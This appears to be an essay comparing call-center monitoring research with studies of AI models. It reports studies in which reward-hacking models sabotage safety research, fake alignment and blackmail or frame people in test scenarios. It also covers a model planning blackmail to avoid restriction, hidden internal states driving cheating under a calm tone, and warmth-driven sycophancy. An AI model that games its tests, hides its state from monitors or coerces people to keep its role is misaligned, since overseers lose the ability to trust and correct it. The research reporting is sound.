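Spillover occurs when pressure on one scored behavior changes unscored conduct. Metric fixation also affects unscored work, but only because scored and unscored tasks compete for the same time. If workers start stealing headsets after the company begins scoring greetings, competition for time can't explain the theft.

Being watched might weaken people's sense of responsibility, so that they behave worse even when they can't game the score. Or practice at gaming the score might carry over, so that someone who falsifies a sales log becomes more willing to break other rules. Studies of people mostly test the effect of being watched, while studies of AI models mostly test the effect of gaming, so their results are harder to compare than they seem.

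### What monitored people do elsewhere

*Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) links monitoring to deviance, which ranges from lateness to theft and sabotage. One of its two studies, as described in *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022), surveyed about 100 employees. Monitored employees were considerably more likely to take breaks without approval, ignore instructions, work slowly on purpose, damage property and steal equipment. The survey can't show that monitoring came first, because employers may monitor more closely where people already steal.

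The other study was an experiment in which 200 US employees did a series of tasks. Those told they would be under electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat, though Mellor doesn't give the size of the difference. The experiment avoids the survey's main weakness because the researchers decided whom to tell. But the cheating took place in the session under surveillance, so it is better evidence that monitoring can backfire than that misconduct spreads to other work.

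In BRINK News' *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, Thiel explained the result by saying that frequently monitored workers feel they no longer control their choices, and so feel less responsible for them. The effect was weaker among employees who thought their company generally treated them fairly.

*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (Belot and Schröder, 2013), later published in *Management Science*, tested spillover more directly with a field experiment. The researchers hired 91 students at €20 each to identify the value and country of origin of 780 euro coins, worth a total of €114.70. Students took the coins home in four boxes and chose an exact time the next day to return them. One group faced no checks. The other two groups knew that the researchers would check one box. Students in one of these groups would lose €1 for more than 10 mistakes, and those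 in the other would lose €15 for more than two. No group faced a penalty for returning coins late or stealing them.

| | No checks | Check, €1 penalty | Check, €15 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Average delay in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Students who stole coins | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 31 |
| Reported working time in minutes | 112 | 113 | 124 |

Students in both monitored groups were about 35 percentage points more likely to be late. Taking more care over the coins doesn't explain this, because the differences in working time were small enough to be due to chance and allowing for them didn't change the result. Belot and Schröder conclude that the students resented being distrusted and retaliated in the way that harmed them least. The size of the penalty barely affected how many were late, which fits this explanation better than anger about losing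 money.

But monitored students also had to come back another day for the rest of their pay. This inconvenience was the same in both groups, so it could explain the lateness equally well. The theft result is also weak evidence that monitoring has no effect on theft, because with about 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a doubling from three thieves to six.

The benefit of monitoring is less certain than Belot and Schröder suggest. They report 40% fewer mistakes under the large penalty, but the averages show a drop of about a third. Mistakes also varied so much between students (standard deviations of 16 and 11) that chance could easily produce such a gap. Their statistical model assumes far less variation, which is why they found the drop highly significant.

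Lying is a useful test of spillover because honesty on one task doesn't use up time needed for honesty on another. In *Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a laboratory experiment, participants reported their own payoffs on two tasks. When the experimenter could see the true result on one task, or punished false reports of it, participants lied less on that task and more on the other. They may have lost some of their sense of responsibility, or they may have recovered the lost income by lying where it was safe. In the second case, monitoring would have shifted lies from one task to the other without making anyone less honest overall.

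*Does Monitoring Reduce the Agent's Preference for Honesty?* makes that explanation less likely. Participants first got used to being monitored or unmonitored in one experiment, then did a simple paid task. Half reported their own scores and could safely cheat, while the researchers verified the scores of the other half. The comparison suggested that people used to monitoring tended toward dishonesty and people used to working unmonitored tended toward honesty.

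In Bhave's call centers, by contrast, supervisors' use of monitoring was not significantly related to counterproductive behavior. But everyone in those centers was monitored. If the harm comes from introducing monitoring at all, as the coin experiment suggests, comparing more monitoring with less would not detect it.

None of these studies taught people to game a score and then examined their other conduct, so they can't show whether, for example, the Irish workers who invented sales became less honest in other ways.

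### Models that learned to cheat on coding tests

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a study of whether misconduct in AI models spreads beyond the scored task. It used coding tasks from the company's real training, where the reward depends on whether a program passes automated tests. A model can pass without solving the problem, for example by making its program exit before any test has run. The grader counts this as a pass because the program ends without an error.

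*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the Anthropic researchers' finding that models that learned such tricks went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with their training. No grader had rewarded any of this. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training in one narrow kind of bad behavior produces many kinds.

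Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave the model hints about ways to cheat. They then measured its conduct in three ways:

- An AI auditor ran 101 scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, and a judge rated the results on eight scales.
- In an office simulation, the model could use blackmail to stop its employer from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI.
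- As a trading assistant, the model could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role.

Misconduct on these tests rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models trained on a version of the tasks without loopholes also misbehaved less. This last result matters most for the comparison with people. Those models were also trained on a score, which changed them, but misconduct did not spread without successful cheating.

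Other evidence is mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to cheat on programming tests. During training, it also became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less so. In 2026 replications on other open models, some models learned to hack reliably but became misaligned in only some runs. Others, trained on a wide variety of hackable tasks, cheated on new coding tasks but showed almost no misconduct elsewhere. Reward hacking can therefore lead to emergent misalignment, but it is not yet clear what makes this likely.

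These experiments also differ from conduct scoring in how blatant the cheating is. Exiting before the tests run is plainly cheating, and a model has probably read many texts that describe it that way. The rubric training in the previous section produced milder gaming, such as stock disclaimers and friendly closing lines like "feel free to ask." The evidence here doesn't show that a model that learns to end every reply with such a line will also blackmail someone.

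### Giving permission to cheat

The Anthropic researchers reduced the spread by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in these tasks. The model still hacked, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a 75–90% reduction in the resulting misalignment.

This technique is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested it in four settings (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). They added requests for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts and removed them after training. The models learned less of that behavior and still learned most of the intended skills. Requests that drew out more of the behavior before training were also more effective at reducing it when used in training. The technique likely works because training changes the model's general tendencies less when the prompt already accounts for the behavior.

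*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similarly sharp split in two small Qwen models. The models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt included an instruction pointing it out, and almost never when the researchers removed that instruction.

In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models that had permission to hack ended up about as well behaved as models that never learned to. Jose and Stastny mention an earlier outside replication that found no measurable benefit from permission. Misalignment was inconsistent in that replication, so there may have been little for permission to prevent.

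Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. Before the coding tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to hack, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Combined scores on the misconduct tests ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The documents had raised the score somewhat before any hacking began, but the difference remained without the test responsible for that increase.

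So a model's stated approval of hacking doesn't show how learning to hack will change it. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents saying that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it cited consequences much more often when explaining its ethical choices. Models that learned to hack without reading those documents showed no such change. The traits that spread seem to depend on what the model associates with hacking. Jose and Stastny suspect that ordinary training text already links hacking with bad character. Their documents could add a new association but not remove that one.

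Permission may also leave some misconduct hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with permission behaved well on standard questions but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if its meaning was the opposite. The problem was smaller when the models learned from their own answers or from examples with written reasoning, both of which are closer to reinforcement learning.

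Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar weakness. When a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code template. A developer who tests for spillover only with ordinary conversation could miss most of it.

### Whether the causes are the same

Thiel and colleagues attribute misconduct to lost agency, and Belot and Schröder to resentment. Both explanations can apply to workers who haven't gamed anything. The leading explanation for models is that rewarding cheating changes the kind of character the model acts out, which doesn't depend on resentment of the grader.

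People and models resemble each other most closely in how they justify themselves. Psychologists call it moral disengagement when people excuse conduct that breaks their own standards, for example by holding their supervisor responsible. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found something like it in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained copies of the model to follow a set of rules, including one against helping with serious harm, and then rewarded the copies for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems.

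By the end of training, these models answered almost as many harmful requests as a copy that hadn't been trained on the rules. But in 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the other copy. A model that learns a rule and is then rewarded for breaking it seems to learn to make excuses too. The other copy became just as harmful while making far fewer excuses, so the excuses can't be necessary for the misconduct, and they may be a by-product in people too.

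A better test would separate two possible explanations, being watched and having a chance to cheat. A call center could score three groups of workers equally strictly, then give them all an unrelated task in which they can safely lie about their results. A fourth, unscored group would provide the comparison.

| Scored group | If being watched causes the spread | If gaming causes the spread |
|---|---|---|
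| No loophole in the score | More lying | No change |
| A loophole that the rules forbid | More lying | More lying |
| The same loophole, with permission to use it | More lying | Little or no change |

Experiments on models have covered all three conditions, and their results mostly fit the last column, although misconduct doesn't always spread when the loophole is forbidden. Studies of people have covered only something like the first condition, and misconduct did spread in them. On present evidence, the two effects look similar but probably have different causes. Both could still occur in people. If so, every scored group would lie more, and the group that used a forbidden loophole would lie most.

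The researchers would have to assign workers to groups at random and compare whole groups, because workers who choose to exploit a loophole may have been less honest to begin with. They would also have to monitor everyone equally strictly. Permission to take a shortcut can feel like trust, and if feeling trusted improved behavior, that would support the fairness explanation.

Experiments on models have not yet tested the effect of unfair grading. A developer could train two models on the same tasks, all without loopholes, and describe the grader as arbitrary or distrustful in one model's prompt and as fair in the other's. If the first model then misbehaved more in unrelated tests, cheating during training could not be the cause, and the evidence on resentful workers would become much more relevant to AI.

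## Emotional labor: scoring the display of feeling

The assessors in Bhave's first call-center study rated, among other things, whether each worker sounded enthusiastic. An item like this scores the display of a feeling the worker may not have, unlike an item for a greeting or an identity check. A worker who has just dealt with an abusive caller still has to sound pleased to take the next call.

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term emotional labor in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a book that drew largely on the work of flight attendants. The term means managing one's feelings, or the expression of them, because a job requires a certain display. Display rules are the expectations about which feelings to show and which to hide. An employer can write these rules into a scorecard or leave workers to pick them up from supervisors and colleagues.

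A worker who doesn't already feel what the rules require can comply in two ways. In surface acting, the worker changes only the expression, putting sympathy into their voice while staying annoyed. In deep acting, the worker tries to change the feeling, for example by imagining having a dead phone line while waiting for news from a hospital. A rater may hear no difference between the two.

Surface acting isn't always gaming. An employer who wants callers to feel that someone took them seriously gets that from a convincing performance, and few managers would take back the points if they learned the worker was bored. It becomes gaming when the performance is too flat to do anything for the caller. Any harm from a good performance may fall on the worker.

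Critics of scored friendliness often claim both that scoring makes the feelings workers display differ from the ones they have, and that this gap harms the workers. Either claim could be true without the other. Stage actors make a living displaying feelings they don't have, apparently without much harm, and workers can wear themselves out being cheerful in a shop where nobody scores them.

### What a score does to an apology

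Suppose a worker feels sympathy on 60 of every 100 calls. When nobody scores apologies, the worker apologizes on 54 of those 60 calls and, out of politeness, on 4 of the other 40. Once the scorecard awards 6 points for expressing regret, the worker apologizes on every call.

| Out of 100 calls | Apologies not scored | Apologies scored |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy felt and shown | 54 | 60 |
| Shown but not felt | 4 | 40 |
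| Felt but not shown | 6 | 0 |
| Neither felt nor shown | 36 | 0 |

Before the change, the worker felt real sympathy in 54 of 58 apologies (93%). Now the figure is 60%, the same as the share of all calls on which the worker feels sympathy, so an apology is no longer evidence of sympathy to the caller. The worker's display didn't match the feeling on 10 calls in 100 before the change and doesn't match it on 40 now, although the worker's feelings haven't changed.

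Deep acting would narrow the gap. If the worker managed to feel sympathy on half of the 40 calls where it was missing, display and feeling would disagree on only 20. So scoring a display can separate it from the feeling, but the size of the gap depends on how workers choose to comply.

In an experiment reported in *Display rules versus display autonomy* (Goldberg and Grandey, 2007), participants worked in a simulated call center and filled in an order form for each of three customers. Some had to be enthusiastic and hide any frustration, while others could express themselves as they liked. Those with display rules reported more exhaustion afterwards and made more errors on the forms. Surface acting, but not deep acting, accounted for the extra exhaustion, which implies that the rules had led people to fake their emotions.

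Surface acting didn't account for the extra errors, which seem to have come more directly from the display rules, perhaps because watching one's tone takes attention away from the form, much as reading a script takes time away from the caller's problem. A hostile customer also increased exhaustion and errors on that call, but the experiment did not confirm the expectation that display rules would make hostility harder to bear.

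This is fairly good evidence that display rules can cause faking, fatigue and mistakes, at least over three calls in a laboratory. But the participants weren't scored on how well they followed the rules. Adding points and consequences should give people more reason to comply, though it won't necessarily change how they comply.

### Whether the gap harms the worker

Most of the evidence on harm comes from surveys. *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (Hülsheger and Schewe, 2011) combined 494 correlations from 95 independent studies. It covered surface acting, deep acting and emotion-rule dissonance, which is the mismatch between what a worker feels and what the display rules require.

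| Correlation with | Surface acting and emotion-rule dissonance | Deep acting |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired well-being | 0.39 to 0.48 | Weak |
| Job attitudes | −0.24 to −0.40 | Weak |
| Performance | −0.05 to −0.20 | 0.18 with emotional performance, 0.37 with customer satisfaction |

A correlation of 0.48 means that two measures share about 23% of their variation, and a correlation of 0.39 means they share about 15%. Those are large figures for workplace research. The correlations with performance are far smaller, with at most 4% of the variation shared. Many workers in a call center could therefore be under strain from faking with hardly any sign of it in their performance figures.

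Hülsheger and Schewe also found that surface acting (faking the required feeling) partly accounted for the link between emotion-rule dissonance (not having that feeling) and poor well-being. Deep acting was associated with more satisfied customers and little strain, which suggests that not all emotional labor is harmful. In *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, Humphrey combined 545 correlations from 175 studies of burnout and job satisfaction and similarly concluded that whether emotional labor harms or benefits employees depends on which kind of acting they use.

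The causation behind all these correlations could also run the other way. An exhausted worker may find it harder to feel sympathetic and so fake sympathy more often. QIC-WD's *Emotional Labor*, a review from a US center that studies the child welfare workforce, notes that this research has looked for factors that go together with emotional labor, not for causes. Pooling more surveys gives a more precise estimate of the correlation but doesn't show which way the causation runs.

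Totterdell and Holman (2003), in *Emotion Regulation in Customer Service Roles*, followed 18 call-center employees for two weeks. Every two hours at work, the employees used pocket computers to rate what they felt, what they expressed, how they had managed their emotions and how well they were performing. They gave ratings on 537 occasions, or about 30 per person. Researchers can use such data to compare a worker's bad hours with the same worker's good ones, so a gloomy temperament can't explain the difference.

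Deep and surface acting again affected employees differently. The theory Totterdell and Holman tested fitted the data only if they defined emotion regulation narrowly, as something done for the organization's goals. Cheering oneself up for one's own sake apparently works differently. But the study covered only 18 people at one workplace, and someone who reported faking and feeling drained at the same moment could have felt drained first.

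Working conditions also seem to affect exhaustion. Wilk and Moynihan (2005), in *Display rule regulators*, studied 940 call-center employees and found that workers in the same job, with presumably similar callers, were more exhausted under some supervisors than under others. Unions may also make a difference, since O'Brady and Doellgast (2021), in *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, linked union influence over monitoring to lower exhaustion.

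The evidence that the gap harms workers is therefore stronger than the evidence that scores widen it. Many surveys link faking with strain, and one experiment suggests that faking causes some of the strain. The claim that scores widen the gap rests on the arithmetic and an experiment on rules. None of these studies varied whether anyone scored the display.

### What training for warmth does to answers

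Developers also want their models to sound caring. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in *Nature*, is the most direct test of how this affects the service. The researchers define warmth as the extent to which a model's replies lead users to see it as well-meaning, friendly and trustworthy.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a 2025 preprint, describes an experiment that began with 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers rewrote the chatbots' 3,667 replies in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. They then compared each model with its original version on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine,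 using 125 questions from the conspiracy theory test and 500 from each of the others.

The warm models' error rates were higher on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. These are large increases, because the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Ibrahim and colleagues also added remarks to the questions, for example that the user felt down or believed a wrong answer.

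| What the researchers added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

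The paper's summary reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above most of these averages. That range presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question. The typical increase is closer to 7 points on ordinary questions and 12 when the user is sad or mistaken.

Several checks suggest that warmth was the cause. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b on one test, and refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. After this training, error rates rose by up to 3 points or fell by up to 13, depending on the model and the question, and were mostly lower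 than in the warm versions.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold styles may differ in more than warmth. If making a reply warmer also made it vaguer, the models may have learned vagueness along with warmth, and the cold rewriting would not reveal this.

They suspect that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model trained on human writing learns both habits. This resembles Jose and Stastny's finding that what a model learns from reward hacking depends on what it associates with hacking. This explanation fits the results for users with false beliefs very well. It fits the general knowledge results less well, because the warm models also made more mistakes on plain trivia questions, where there was nobody to contradict.

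The preprint also reports a test in which two of the original models were simply told to be warm. Such an instruction is the closest thing a model has to a display rule. Errors rose again, by up to 14 points when the user held a false belief, but less consistently than after training. Goldberg and Grandey's participants also made more mistakes when told to be enthusiastic. The causes are probably different, because models don't tire. People's errors should increase with fatigue over a shift, while a model's should depend mainly on what the user has said.

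These models learned warmth by imitation, and nobody scored their replies during training. If a rubric were used, the outcome would depend on how many points it gave for warmth and for correctness. Suppose warmth is worth 10 points, and a warm style raises the chance of earning them from 50% to 100% while making a wrong answer 7.4 percentage points more likely. The style gains 5 points on average for warmth, so a correct answer would have to be worth more than 67 points for the style to lower the average total score. For sad users, accuracy falls by 11.9 percentage points, and the threshold is 42 points.

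Reinforcement learning could do better than this calculation suggests because it can find replies that are both warm and accurate. This would require a judge that can tell which replies are accurate and a rubric that gives accuracy more weight than Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics did. Wang and colleagues tested something closer to scored warmth when they deliberately added a bonus for a friendly tone, which eliminated most of the model's gains on health questions.

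In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after many users complained of excessive flattery. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) mentions the episode as a practical consequence of sycophancy, which researchers trace partly to training on people's ratings. Such ratings can favor a pleasing answer over a correct one, and a survey at the end of a call might do the same.

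### Whether a model's display can hide something

A worker who surface-acts feels one thing and shows another. To look for anything comparable in a model, a researcher needs a measure of its internal state that doesn't depend on what it writes. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built such a measure for the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers started with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each one, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. Each story was about a character with that emotion but did not use the word itself. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it processed the stories. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result was an emotion vector, a pattern of activity that goes with that emotion in particular.

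The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still sounded happy.

The researchers also tested what they call steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activity or subtracting one while it works. They used seven coding tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, so the model could either report this or cheat. It cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they strongly added it. Cheating fell from about 65% to 10% as they moved from subtracting the "calm" vector to adding it.

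On one of these tasks, the model had to add up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. It cheated in 30% of attempts without steering and in every attempt when steered moderately toward "desperate", yet its text showed no clear sign of desperation. Steering it away from "calm" also made it cheat every time, but those runs showed strain in the text, with interruptions and words in capital letters. A judge scoring the text for composure would have passed the "desperate" runs and marked down the ones with "calm" subtracted.

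So a model's behavior can change with an internal pattern that its tone doesn't reveal. But the researchers introduced the pattern themselves, so the result shows that such a gap is possible, not that it arises in normal use. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting state, like the anger a worker carries from one call to the next, and found no convincing evidence of one, though they could not rule it out.

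The closest example to surface acting without steering came from a test of an earlier version of the model. Playing a company's email assistant, the model learned that an executive was about to restrict its access and was having an affair. The "desperate" pattern was strong while the model planned to blackmail him, but the email it drafted was polite and professional. The model had spelled out the urgency in its private reasoning, though, so anyone who could read that reasoning would have seen it. The mismatch was between the reasoning and the email, as when a worker swears with the line on mute and then apologizes politely.

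Training can also change a model's display and internal state together. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the finished model with the version that had only learned to predict text. In the finished model, patterns such as "brooding" and "gloomy" were stronger, and "playful" and "exuberant" were weaker. When a user called the model basically perfect, the earlier version replied that it was flattered, while the finished one replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. This looks more like deep acting, in which the feeling changes along with the expression. The researchers picked this example because the patterns had changed a lot, so it may not be typical.

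The outcome could be different if a developer trained a model directly on the emotion it displays. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that penalizing a model for showing negative emotion might leave the internal pattern in place and teach the model to conceal it. They say this concealment could spread to other kinds of secrecy, much as cheating on coding tests has spread to other misconduct. These are predictions, since they didn't train a model that way.

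A developer could use the vectors to check this by having a judge deduct points for any sign of frustration during training, then giving the model impossible tasks and comparing its text with its "frustrated" pattern. If the text no longer showed frustration but the pattern was as strong as before, the model would have learned something like surface acting. If both faded, the result would be closer to deep acting, or the training might have changed how the model represents frustration so that the old vector no longer detected it. This experiment could in some ways be cleaner than any in a call center, because researchers who study workers have to rely on what people say about their own feelings.

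Steering also supports the link between warmth and sycophancy. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. When a user said that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence. With "loving" added, it called the paintings a profound gift. Reducing warmth is therefore only a partial remedy, and Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for a model that can disagree kindly, as a trusted adviser would.

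None of this shows that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behavior that resemble those of an emotional person, and say that these patterns don't imply any experience. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* compares this with a laptop's memory: the laptop stores and retrieves information, but nobody thinks it experiences remembering. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly describes the best current evidence as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

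The claim that faking emotion harms workers has no established counterpart in models, because nobody knows whether models can be harmed. The claim that scoring can make displayed emotion differ from internal state doesn't depend on that question. If a model learned to sound calm while a desperation-like internal state drove it to cheat, it would be harder to monitor whether or not it felt anything.

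### The EU ban on inferring workers' emotions

The EU's AI Act also separates display from feeling. It prohibits AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" (as quoted by the law firm Wiggin) at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to employers who use such systems and, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, covers the whole employment relationship, from recruitment to dismissal.

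The European Commission announced guidelines explaining the ban in February 2025, in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*. In one of the examples, a call center violates the Act by using webcams and voice recognition to track emotions such as anger in its employees. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, by the law firm CMS, says that the ban does not cover a call center's use of voice recognition to track its customers' emotions. The ban also does not cover software that infers emotions from written text, because text is not biometric data.

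Among the products that Christl described, a system that rates a worker's empathy from tone of voice appears to fall under the ban. Software that searches a transcript for "thank you" and "calm down" probably doesn't, though this is less certain because the guidelines' exception is for written text and a transcript starts as a voice recording. An employer can therefore still reward workers for saying they are sorry, but it can't have software judge from their voices whether they mean it.

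The guidelines also seem to allow emotion recognition for training workers, provided that the results don't reach the human resources department or affect assessment, promotion or anything else in the working relationship. But *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that the Act itself contains no such exception. An employer who uses it is relying on the Commission's reading of the law, which a court could reject.

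The ban is still in force. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment added two prohibitions and withdrew nothing that already applied. It also postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include emotion recognition where the Act permits it. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new date as December 2, 2027, so a call center that tracks its customers' moods by voice has until then to comply.

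Because the ban protects natural persons, it doesn't stop a developer from examining the internal activity behind the emotions a model displays. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest doing this routinely, by measuring emotion vectors while a model is in use and flagging a conversation for review when a pattern such as desperation becomes unusually strong.

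## Evasion: behaving differently when unobserved

A rater can score only the work that reaches them. Evasion means changing what the rater sees, or behaving differently when unobserved. It differs from gaming, which changes what the rater gives credit for.

Suppose a call center asks each caller for a satisfaction rating and counts it toward the last worker they spoke to. One worker takes 100 calls a week. Ninety callers are content and would give 9 out of 10, while ten are furious and would give 2, for an average of 8.3. If the worker transfers the ten furious callers to a colleague just before their calls end, the average rises to 9.0. This is evasion, because those ten calls are missing from the worker's score. The other ninety ratings are sincere, and a manager who replayed those calls would find nothing to correct. It would be gaming if the worker kept the ten callers and begged them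 for a 9, because the score would then cover every call but include inflated ratings.

A worker who transfers angry callers because they need the billing department is just doing the job. A needless transfer that hides a bad call is evasion. It is also gaming if the scorecard gives points for "referred to a specialist when needed", because the worker earns undeserved credit.

Distinguishing evasion from gaming is useful because they need different remedies. A stricter judge can catch gaming on the calls it scores, but not evasion on calls it never receives. To detect evasion, the manager has to look for missing calls, for example by comparing how often each worker transfers calls.

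### The electronic panopticon

Researchers in Britain have argued since the 1990s about whether monitoring in call centers had become so complete that workers could not evade it.

Jeremy Bentham's 1791 design for a prison, the Panopticon, put a guard in a central tower with a view into every cell. The prisoners could not tell when the guard was looking, so they would behave as if they were always being watched. The philosopher Michel Foucault later used the design as a metaphor for surveillance in society. Fernie and Metcalf (1998), in *(Not) Hanging on the Telephone*, applied the metaphor to call centers.

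The economists Fernie and Metcalf visited four organizations, three of them call centers, to study why employers choose different kinds of pay. They were amazed by how closely managers could monitor behavior and measure output with software. At one center, 27 employees handled more than 400,000 calls a year. Fernie and Metcalf wrote that the tyranny of the assembly line was "but a Sunday school picnic" compared with this kind of control, and that Bentham's prison "was truly the vision of the future" for call centers.

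Bain and Taylor (2000), in *Entrapped by the 'electronic panopticon'?*, argued against the idea that monitoring had "rendered perfect" the supervisor's power. They pointed to employees at a telecommunications call center who found ways to resist. They also thought that writers who borrowed from Foucault tended to leave out resistance, and so mistook what managers attempted for what they achieved.

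Fernie and Metcalf had conceded part of this. In a passage reproduced in For Work / Against Work's *Call Centres*, an online collection of excerpts from both sides, they report that disaffected workers still avoided work. Some answered a call and said nothing until the caller gave up. Others stayed on the line after the caller had hung up, so no new call could get through. Answering silently is partly gaming, since the system counts a call that the worker never really took. Staying on the line is evasion, because the equipment registers the worker as busy.

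The dispute therefore depends on how much Fernie and Metcalf were claiming. If they meant that monitored workers can't resist, a single call center where workers do proves them wrong. If they meant only that monitoring leaves much less room for resistance, such examples don't settle the matter, because nobody knows how much workers would have resisted without monitoring.

### Gaps that workers found

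Woodcock's later study, *Working the Phones* (2017), describes at greater length the insurance call center where some workers reset their break timers. Nobody could listen to all the recorded calls, but Woodcock found that fear of an old recording kept workers' behavior in check. Most of the avoidance happened between calls.

Each shift began with a "buzz session", in which supervisors ran games and went over the rules for as long as they chose. Workers prolonged it by pretending to be interested and asking questions. One person asking too many would have looked suspicious, so they nodded or raised their eyebrows to get others to join in. On the best days they delayed the first call by 45 minutes. The supervisors may not have minded much, since the session kept them off the call floor too.

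Another opportunity to rest came when the automatic dialer ran out of numbers. An error message appeared on some workers' screens, and a supervisor had to load a new list by hand. Workers who saw the message rested before reporting it, and colleagues disapproved of anyone who reported it at once.

One worker tried to avoid work by hanging up whenever a customer answered, then pretending to write notes. A supervisor noticed that his records showed almost no time spent talking, and the company fired him in the middle of the shift. The supervisors then held an emergency meeting of at least half an hour to warn everyone else.

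This evidence partly supports both sides. The software exposed a worker whose numbers were odd, as Fernie and Metcalf would have expected. But it didn't expose workers who jointly avoided work when the system had nothing to record, or when a supervisor had their own reasons not to intervene.

Supervisors' discretion was just as important in Glasgow. For the thesis *A job worth doing?* (2011), Hastings interviewed staff and sat beside workers at three call centers: a city council's inquiry line, a technical help line for computer games, and a company that sold products for other firms. Workers at all three could stop new calls by entering a code for finishing notes or attending to a personal need, and many used these codes to take unofficial breaks. At the sales company, some team leaders agreed to slow periods in return for extra effort at other times.

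Even the people monitoring calls could be on the workers' side. Salespeople who had baited a rude customer told friends in the monitoring department, who saved the funniest recordings so the workers could enjoy them again.

Workers also rolled their eyes or pulled faces while speaking politely, since the telephone carried only sound. They could put a caller on hold to complain to a coworker nearby. A rater listening to the recording would hear good service, which the caller may well have received.

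Hastings found that workers bent rules far more often than they broke them. Serious offenses, such as hanging up on difficult callers or recording false sales, did occur, but they were known mostly from stories about people who had been fired. This is what one would expect if monitoring deterred serious misconduct but not minor misconduct.

Some workers used gaps in monitoring to treat callers better. *That type of thing does give you a boost* (Hastings and Cumbers, 2019) drew on 82 interviews and included a help line for workplace disputes in England among its workplaces. One salesperson often abandoned a sale if the product would cost the customer money, and said managers would have disliked this had they known. A council worker broke the rules by phoning refuse depots directly to sort out a missed collection. Evasion isn't always bad for callers, especially when the scorecard rewards something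 that harms them. However, people tend to tell interviewers about the rules they broke for good reasons, so the interviews may overrepresent such cases.

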